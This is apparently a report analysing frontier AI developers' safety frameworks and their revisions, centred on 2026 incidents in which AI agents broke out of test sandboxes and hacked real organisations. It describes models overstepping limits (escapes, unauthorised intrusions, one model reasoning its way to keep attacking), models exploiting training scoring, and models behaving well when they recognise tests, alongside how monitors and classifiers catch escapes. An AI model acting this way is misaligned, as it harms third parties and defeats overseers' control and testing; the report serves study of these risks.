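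As hazard analysis, OpenAI's case is worse than if nobody had thought of the danger. The company had described the hazard, built monitors that could detect it and received several warnings, but it applied the monitors to these tests only after the attack.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut off its sandboxes' outside connections, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, have testers attack them and extend its monitoring.

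Some of the changes repair this particular failure, and others would help against an escape by a different route:

| Change | What it addresses | Value against a different escape |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the shared service from the test environment | The route the agents used | Small |
| Blocking ExploitGym | The test that prompted the attack | Small, because agents also met impossible tasks in training |
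| Shutting down the research model | The model that led the attack | Limited, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part |
| Running untrusted code in separate virtual machines, behind two layers of network controls | Any model that breaks out of one layer | Large, if the layers do not share a weakness |
| Monitoring the reasoning of capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests | Misbehaviour that shows in a model's reasoning or actions | Large, if somebody responds |
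| Rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken, and for distrusting unauthorised instructions | The behaviour behind the attack | Uncertain |
| Rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test | The delays from May to July | Large, if staff follow them |

The general repairs go beyond fly-fix-fly. OpenAI now designs its research systems on the assumption that a model will break through one of the barriers, just as safety engineers assume that any single safeguard will fail. Changing what models learn to do when given an impossible task also addresses an earlier cause of the escapes than adding another barrier to the sandbox would.

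Monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, which may help explain why the company did not monitor everything before. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators, so the system uses the most computing power on the cases most likely to matter.

It is harder to judge how well the changes work. Consultants at CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings about the incident, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's investigation or its fixes. In late August, OpenAI was still building some of the measures, including tools to halt tests across the company and to stop a test when nobody answers an alarm. It also warned that future incidents might not resemble this one, which is a concern when a company has tuned its monitors on the last incident.

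By November, OpenAI's account of its risk management began with containment during research, which corrects the mismatch in the 2025 framework.

### A recurrence in September

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, according to 凤凰网. The company searched its records and found earlier unauthorised connections that nobody had noticed at the time. It began a full review of the model's behaviour. This escape preceded OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases.

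This counts against the August changes more than a repeat of the July attack would have. A repeat would have meant that OpenAI had botched one particular repair, but this was a failure of measures meant to work against escapes in general. The undetected connections are more worrying than the escape itself, because OpenAI had presented wider monitoring as its way of finding such things early. However, OpenAI had said in August that it was still moving some research to the new systems, so the September model may have been running with incomplete safeguards. The company also stopped training this time, whereas in June its staff let the test continue.

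*The New York Times* counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into organisations or tried to, including the websites of American government agencies. Nobody had told the models to do this in any of the incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research group, told the paper that the problem was in one sense particular to OpenAI, because of its poor safety measures and careless training, but that other AI companies were not much better.

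### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April, about three months before the company noticed.

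These models did not have to break out of their test environment, because it already had an open internet connection. The environment belonged to Irregular, and the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They had instructions to break into a fictional target, and when they came across real systems, they mostly took them for part of the exercise. One model obtained several hundred rows of an organisation's data, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the site hosting it took it down.

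The models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

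Anthropic's safeguards had much the same gap as OpenAI's. The models had their safety training, but Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for customers, to measure the models' full ability. It says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic also says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

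Anthropic's checks were also unlikely to find the problem. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If a company reviewed a random 1 percent of its transcripts, a hypothetical figure, it would have about a 6 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six.

Anthropic had anticipated part of the danger. In early April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, because its staff were using many more autonomous agents and Mythos was valuable enough to attract capable attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, stopped developing most new product features, and blocked outgoing connections from its computing clusters by default. The effort came before any incident that the company knew about. But Anthropic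 says it "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company explains that a test can look low-risk when all its targets are fictional.

OpenAI seems to have made a similar assumption. Both companies saw dangerous-capability tests mainly as a way to measure danger, and gave less attention to the danger of running them. These tests combine a very capable model with instructions to attack, weaker safeguards and thousands of attempts. A hazard analysis of a company's whole operation would have included the tests, but a framework organised around model releases can easily leave them out.

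How Anthropic trained its models is better evidence of foresight. In February 2026 its staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to exploit the way it was scored, so they discarded three days of training and changed the exercises responsible. In April the company froze changes to its production training exercises for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the exercises. These steps changed what a model learned, and Anthropic took them before it knew of any break-in.

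Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms and left the exercises in use. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the three incidents. To test this, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises in which models could cheat. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is evidence that flawed exercises can contribute to such behaviour, but it does not establish that they caused these break-ins.

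In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In August it still blamed operational security, but also named two alignment problems: reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both in earlier system cards, so Anthropic, too, had identified these hazards without making sure that its tests could contain them.

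Anthropic's repairs also include both specific and general ones. The specific repairs include telling a model in its prompt not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. Testers should also check before each test that the environment is sealed, and confirm that the tasks are possible. The most important general repair is a classifier that detects an attempted escape, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike OpenAI's August system, it does not depend on staff answering an alarm. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow the new practices.

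### Escapes elsewhere

Sealing the test environment would not prevent every such incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model had no barrier to escape. The limit on how the model would use that access failed, and only the model's own behaviour or close supervision could have enforced it.

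Google and Meta have also disclosed comparable incidents, according to 凤凰网. Carelessness at one company cannot fully explain incidents at several developers and a government institute, although it may explain why OpenAI has had the most known cases. The number of known cases also depends on who has searched for them. 凤凰网 does not list xAI, which could mean that its models have stayed inside their test environments or that nobody has searched the records. Anthropic found its three cases only by searching, and neither of the two victims it had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

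## What has led developers to revise their thresholds and commitments?

The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to announce a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. This seems to be the only major revision of a leading framework whose stated causes include an incident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly revised their policies because their tests stopped giving clear results, they came to doubt that they could build a safeguard they had promised, or they worried that competitors would not follow the same rules.

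Developers can have good reasons to revise their safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe theirs as living documents, and engineers also reopen a hazard log when they learn something new. But while some revisions reduce a risk, others increase the risk a company will accept.

### The main revisions

Anthropic has the best record of its changes, because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log going back to the first version of September 2023. OpenAI listed its main changes in its April 2025 framework. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and has explained its revisions more briefly.

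| Developer and date | Before | After | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fixed tests every three months, with a sixfold safety buffer | An argument that the model is far enough below each threshold, with full testing every six months | Tests could not support the buffer, and the schedule was too tight |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Would pause or add other protections if safeguards were not ready | May pause; following the framework may depend on what other developers do | Competition |
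| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before building a model at the current level | Review every threshold when safeguards move up a level | Thresholds did not fit neatly into levels |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test at every doubling of effective computing power | Test any release that might reach a threshold | More frequent releases, and abilities that grew without as much training (inferred) |
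| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model only if its risk, with safeguards, is Medium or lower | Release a High model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Experience with the policy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Track persuasion, and nuclear and radiological threats | Track none of these | Narrower criteria; nuclear threats are hard to study without classified information |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No provision for a rival's release | May adjust safeguards after a rival's release | Competition |
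| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Security need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any working for a state | Analysis of threats; feasibility (inferred) |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for manipulation; safety cases before public release | A threshold for manipulation; safety cases for some internal use too | Research; law (inferred) |
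| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Company goals, and recommendations it does not promise to follow alone | Competition, infeasible safeguards, unclear tests and slow government action |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The April 2025 framework | A rewrite, announced but apparently unpublished | An incident and new evidence of capability |

### Tests that stopped giving clear answers

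Anthropic's first policy relied on tests it had chosen in advance. To notice a dangerous ability well before a model acquired it, the company was supposed to run the tests every three months and leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules and disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished its most recent tests three days late and had replaced some of the tasks named in the policy. It had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to predict a model's abilities that precisely. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe.

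Anthropic then replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. There was a good case for the change, because fixed tests can miss a new danger and hurried staff may run bad ones. The new rule was also stricter in one way, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company to treating a model as having passed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. But the change made compliance harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic could admit to being "three days late" only because its policy had set a precise deadline.

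Even this looser method did not settle how high the risk was. Anthropic said that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

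The threshold for automating AI research has been even harder to define. Under the 2025 policy, one threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be confident of this. Two weeks later, Anthropic published a completely rewritten policy. The new threshold requires either that a model replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress accelerate dramatically for reasons connected with automation.

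Anthropic has clarified the second condition twice. In April it explained that progress in AI abilities had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools doubled the rate of progress but a shortage of chips halved it again. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady overall rate would not suggest. The drawback is that a company could become very dependent on AI researchers without crossing the threshold.

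OpenAI's December 2023 framework required evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 2025, new reasoning methods could improve models' abilities without as much additional training, and OpenAI was releasing models more often. A rule based on computing power would have missed some of these improvements, so OpenAI now tests before each release instead.

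### Requirements changed shortly before they applied

Anthropic made two of its revisions in the eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. On 31 March 2025, it dropped its original policy's requirement to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed a model at the current one. It argued that thresholds for different dangers do not come in matching levels, and that it made more sense to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

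That may be a sensible way to organise thresholds, but the promise would have required Anthropic to work out how to recognise the next danger before building a model one step away from it. The May 2025 policy still did not define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, but it committed Anthropic to doing so before training or deploying a model that needed them.

The second revision took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It explained that the main danger from biological and chemical weapons came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model.

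This is reasoning about causes, as in a hazard analysis, but it has a gap, because one insider who stole a model and published it online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded copy. Anthropic did not say that protecting against sophisticated insiders had proved too difficult. Difficulty plausibly played a part, but that is only an inference from the timing.

Both revisions weaken the claim that Anthropic had set its limits in advance. The company had the classifiers ready before it needed them, but in the week before launch it was still deciding which kinds of thieves its security had to stop.

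### OpenAI's missing rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would change the Preparedness Framework. It attributed the change to the Hugging Face incident and to evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. It wanted the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to take more account of the environments in which models operate.

News reports were blunter than OpenAI about why it was rewriting its safety framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the framework, most of it from December 2023, no longer suitable for its systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) called the framework obsolete. In its announcement, OpenAI says it needs a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing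 framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. It has released several related documents since August, including its September guidelines on safety cases for training and its November account of managing risk. On 9 November it also introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its safety news page. None of these replaces the April 2025 framework, under which OpenAI cleared Astra for release.

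OpenAI has therefore changed its practice faster than its main policy. This is better than the reverse, since a monitor protects people whether or not a framework mentions it. But OpenAI can more easily abandon a practice described in a blog post than a requirement in its framework. eWeek points out that it is not yet clear whether OpenAI will turn its emergency measures into permanent requirements.

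### OpenAI's provision for a rival's release

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It says it would do so only if it announces the change, overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and it stays more protective than the other developer.

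OpenAI's reason is that such a release would raise the risk to the world and leave its own safeguards with less to prevent. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for cyberattacks and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, those 95 can use it instead. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent few attacks but still hinder people who want to repair software.

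The argument depends on the two models being close substitutes, but an attacker might do better with both than with either alone, or the rival might fix its safeguards a month later. It is also unclear what baseline OpenAI would use to judge whether overall risk had increased. Almost any relaxation would look small compared with the already high danger after the rival's release, while the condition would be much harder to satisfy if the baseline were the world before that release.

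The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops two companies from taking turns using each other's relaxations as an excuse, because the less protective company cannot cite the more protective one. But every company with such a rule could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less noticed way. The framework instructs the Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This instruction does not repeat the conditions about public announcement and staying ahead of the rival, so a competitor's carelessness could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI formally adjusting anything.

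*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, attributed the provision to growing pressure to release models quickly and noted that critics had accused OpenAI of lowering its safety standards. A fair reply is that an announced adjustment with published conditions is better than an unannounced one. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under this provision.

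Anthropic and Google DeepMind both made allowances for competitors before OpenAI did. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted something similar. OpenAI's allowance, two months later, attracted more criticism, though its conditions were clearer than Google DeepMind's.

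### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards were in place to "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research centre GovAI, interprets the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's promise was not unusual, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies shared.

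The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's plans include maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and meeting the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it says are not "hard commitments". Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

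#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for its revisions. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Second, some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for a single company. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which said that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Third, Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as the dangers became clearer, but they had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.

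Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. This worked for ASL-3 because the company could build the safeguards at a reasonable cost. At the next level, the tests would have been uncertain and Anthropic might have been unable to build the safeguards, so it could have had to stop without being able to show anybody that its model was dangerous.

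It says it could have avoided this by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that compliance would be easy, but that doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose. Openly retreating from a commitment is more honest than defining it loosely.

Anthropic's other argument is that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

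A pause by Anthropic would reduce total risk only if it removed more risk than it added by causing the company to fall behind, for example because other companies would gain influence and safety research would slow down. Anthropic's argument holds only if the added risk is larger, but the company has not published an estimate of either. It also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the change was a precaution against having to keep a promise in circumstances that the company considered likely.

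#### The critics' case

Critics object that the promise to pause was valuable because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company, and that a company commits to little if it will pause only when that suits it. Anthropic's own assessment gives them some support, because in it the company credits the earlier policy with forcing it to build better classifiers. If binding requirements produced those safeguards, removing the requirements could weaken the incentive to build future ones.

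Anthropic hopes that public goals will have the same effect. It met a testing goal in October, almost three months early, which is encouraging, but Anthropic chose that goal partly because it seemed achievable. A requirement to pause is most useful when a company finds it can't do what it had hoped.

People have also disagreed over what Anthropic originally promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants compared the policy with an earlier essay on this type of commitment, which said that companies would delay development if needed to get safeguards in place. One participant accepted that this did not explicitly mean a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to assume an unstated exception for cases where competitors kept going. The essay had also warned that careful developers might be the only ones to follow such rules.

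The October 2024 footnote complicates the critics' account, because the commitment was never wholly unconditional. But the footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its requirements only if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The 2026 policy dropped the general commitment before any competitor had done so.

In an appendix to its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate research on a large scale, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a convincing case for the model's safety, and Anthropic must then match them. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Such a race is probably the most likely situation,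 and it would put a careful company under the most pressure to carry on.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

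The charge of inconsistency is serious, and Anthropic's argument about competitors is at best a partial answer, because Anthropic is one of the competitors other companies worry about. However, the number of signatures is poor evidence about the value of a pause. Some signatories want AI development to go faster, so they presumably had other reasons for objecting to Anthropic.

Anthropic's later behaviour partly supports each side. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April though no rule required it to, and Amodei has since announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These decisions are evidence that the company will still hold models back. But it can resume releases whenever it chooses, which is what the critics dislike about the new policy.

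### What the law requires

Legal requirements have mostly led developers to write additional documents, without changing the thresholds in their older frameworks. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework, which CIO Dive reported was a response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

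The law did bring some risks back, however. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but its legal framework includes harmful manipulation, which the EU code lists as a risk. Nuclear and radiological threats returned in the same way. Google DeepMind presented its manipulation threshold as a result of research, but introduced it two months after the EU code came out, so the law may have contributed.

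The main duties are these:

| | California's SB 53 | The EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks; publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment | Assess the systemic risks, determine that they are acceptable, and normally send the EU's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market |
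| After an incident | Report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Send a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Use inside the company | Assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state regular summaries | Covers development in principle, but lawyers dispute how far the underlying law reaches |

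Under both systems, companies are asked to look ahead but decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. The law would therefore have required an explanation for changes like the two contested ones, if they had been made to a framework it covers, but it would not have prevented them.

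The EU code goes further. Companies that sign it agree not to continue with a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable, and to keep their analysis current. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training or a new integration increases the risk.

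California's incident rules have a high threshold. Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, but it might count under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. That part applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to produce it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Near misses, which safety engineers most want to hear about, could easily fall outside these rules.

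#### Does EU law reach internal testing?

The July break-in began during a test inside OpenAI, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. The EU's AI Act, which underlies the code, exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue this exemption covers such tests.

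One argument against applying the exemption is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part in the break-in. Another is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies. This second argument is weaker because the drafters seem to have had planned trials in mind, not accidental escapes. Under the code, companies should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law it is meant to implement.

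OpenAI says its legal framework covers models it has released, and internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A sandbox escape would seem to be such a risk, at least under California's rules, which expressly cover internal use.

The dispute may soon be settled. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Since August, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the exemption does cover internal tests, European law will mostly apply after the stage at which the 2026 escapes happened.

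### Competition and infeasible safeguards

Some of the revisions fit either fly-fix-fly or proactive hazard analysis fairly well. OpenAI's August announcement followed a failure, as in fly-fix-fly, though the company was also responding to a danger that its tests had revealed. Anthropic's 2024 changes were a mild form of fly-fix-fly applied to the policy itself. The company worked under its rules for a year, found which parts did not work, and fixed them.

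A developer that revises a threshold because of competition changes its risk acceptance criterion, though nothing has failed and nobody has discovered that the hazard is smaller than they thought. The revision is therefore neither fly-fix-fly nor proactive hazard analysis. In the laundry example, this would be like raising the limit from Medium to Serious because a cheaper laundry across town had no fusible plug, even though the boiler would be just as likely to burst.

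Developers can object that their risks, unlike a boiler's, are shared. If the two laundries stood side by side and either boiler could destroy both, a hospital that shut down its own would still be in danger from its neighbour's. It might do more good by staying in business and persuading the neighbour to fit a plug. This is a safety argument, and an STPA diagram can include competitors and regulators. But an analyst would have to examine the alternatives and give evidence that continuing was less dangerous than stopping. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such an analysis.

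Safety engineers have a procedure for a safeguard that turns out to be infeasible. They look for another design, and if they find none, someone with enough authority may accept the remaining risk on the record. The risk keeps its rating, so everybody can see what that person accepted. Anthropic's new policy is similar in that it keeps the stricter recommendations as a standard and requires Risk Reports to describe any gap between the recommendations and the company's actual safeguards. But the standard is mostly a "strong argument" that the risk is low, which is much less definite than a rating, and nobody outside the company has to agree to the gap.

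OpenAI now also favours rules that would bind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its proposal for common thresholds at which every company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. It has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it. Shared rules would remove much of the reason for the two contested revisions, but companies waiting for them still have to decide what to do about the models they are building now.

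Competition can explain that decision, but it doesn't change whether the developer is practising fly-fix-fly or proactive hazard analysis. The Air Force built its Atlas silos before it had finished testing the missiles because it was racing the Soviet Union, and it was still practising fly-fix-fly. A developer that drops an infeasible safeguard is still analysing hazards if it works out another way to control the hazard, but not if it carries on and waits to see what happens.

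## Can hazards be analysed in advance when behaviour cannot be specified?

Nobody can specify in advance everything a frontier model will do, but developers can still name the losses they want to prevent and put up barriers against them. They need experiments to find out whether the barriers hold. They can also reasonably learn from real failures, under conditions that they have to establish before they start. Some people argue that because models are unpredictable, developers have to operate them, see what goes wrong and repair it. Others argue that the same unpredictability makes repair after failure the wrong method.

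### The case against relying on repair

The same debate has already arisen over self-driving cars, whose makers often tested prototypes on the road and fixed each problem as it came up. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, argue that this approach works best for a rigorously engineered system that is "nearly perfect to begin with", and only if the repairs do not change the design enough to create new dangers.

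A repair can introduce a new fault, so a company that relies on road testing alone would have to start counting its safe miles from zero after every repair. Companies are also tempted to stop counting a failure once they believe they have fixed it, but then no number of failures would count as evidence against the car's safety. Such a belief is especially hard to check if the fix involved retraining a machine-learning system, because the engineers would have to show that they had found the real cause.

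Frontier AI developers retrain their models often, so they face both problems. For example, well-meant changes in an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, which was a new fault.

Repairing the faults found in testing reduces failures less when each fault is rare. Suppose two models each fail once in 1,000 uses. The first has ten faults, each of which appears once in 10,000 uses. The second has 1,000 faults, each of which appears once in a million. A developer tries each model 100,000 times, then perfectly repairs every fault it saw. In both cases it sees about 100 failures and has no known faults left. It will almost certainly have found all ten faults in the first model, which now hardly ever fails. In the second it will have found about 95 of the 1,000, and the failure rate will have fallen by less than a tenth. Koopman and colleagues expect failures on the road to look more like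 the second case.

All this assumes that the developer notices the failures. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Wentworth, concerns cases where the developer notices too late or not at all. Wentworth accepts that trial and error works in most technical fields and thinks humanity would probably survive if it worked for advanced AI, so he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail. Two well-known possibilities are that AI abilities jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first try, and that a model behaves well to deceive its testers.

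Wentworth also gives a more ordinary example, in which a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers write software that fails silently, so the dashboard improves but the customers' experience does not. Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training favours what they rate highly, has the same effect, because it fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see. In one real case, a neural network learned to hold a hand in front of a ball so that it appeared to a human observer to be grasping the ball.

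Sometimes nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test of an engine would have revealed how lead harmed people over decades.

Wentworth puts the probability that trial and error will fail to align artificial general intelligence close to 1. A critic replied in the comments that he had treated success as all or nothing. The critic argued that human feedback repairs some problems and hides others, so it might still be enough if the task is moderately difficult. The critic is right to doubt the probability, because a list of ways to fail does not show how likely they are. But the claim that feedback hides some problems does not depend on that probability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) now provides some direct evidence for it, reporting that several of the properties that let monitors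 catch misbehaviour are weakening.

### What a clean test record can prove

Even a developer that looks carefully can learn only so much from tests that find nothing. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95 percent upper bound on *p* by asking which failure rate would make such a clean record just 5 percent likely:

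(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If people use the model 100 million times, that rate would mean 300,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the developer cannot tell from these trials. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million clean trials.

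Anthropic's break-ins were failures of this rare kind. They occurred at a rate of about one in 23,500, so a tester would need roughly 70,000 independent trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Evaluations can therefore miss a fault that is common enough to appear in use. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, says that working on safety cases made him confront this problem.

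The 3/*n* rule is also optimistic, because real trials seldom meet its assumptions. The table shows what 1,000 trials could establish in some invented cases:

| The 1,000 trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| All clean, independent and typical of real use | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| All clean, but consisting of 100 situations in ten near-identical versions | 3% | 3 million |
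| A failure at trial 900, then a repair and 100 clean trials | 3% | 3 million |
| All clean, but the model recognised all except 100 as tests | 3% | 3 million |
| All clean, but the model recognised all except ten as tests | 26% | 26 million |

In the second row, the trials depend on each other. If a model gives a safe answer to a question, it will probably give one to the same question with two words changed. In the extreme case, all ten versions always produce the same result, and the developer learns no more than it would from 100 trials. The third row applies Koopman's rule about starting again after a repair.

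The last two rows assume that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the other trials give evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognised every test, the clean record would put no limit on its failure rate in use. A developer can't easily correct for this because it doesn't know exactly how many tests the model recognised.

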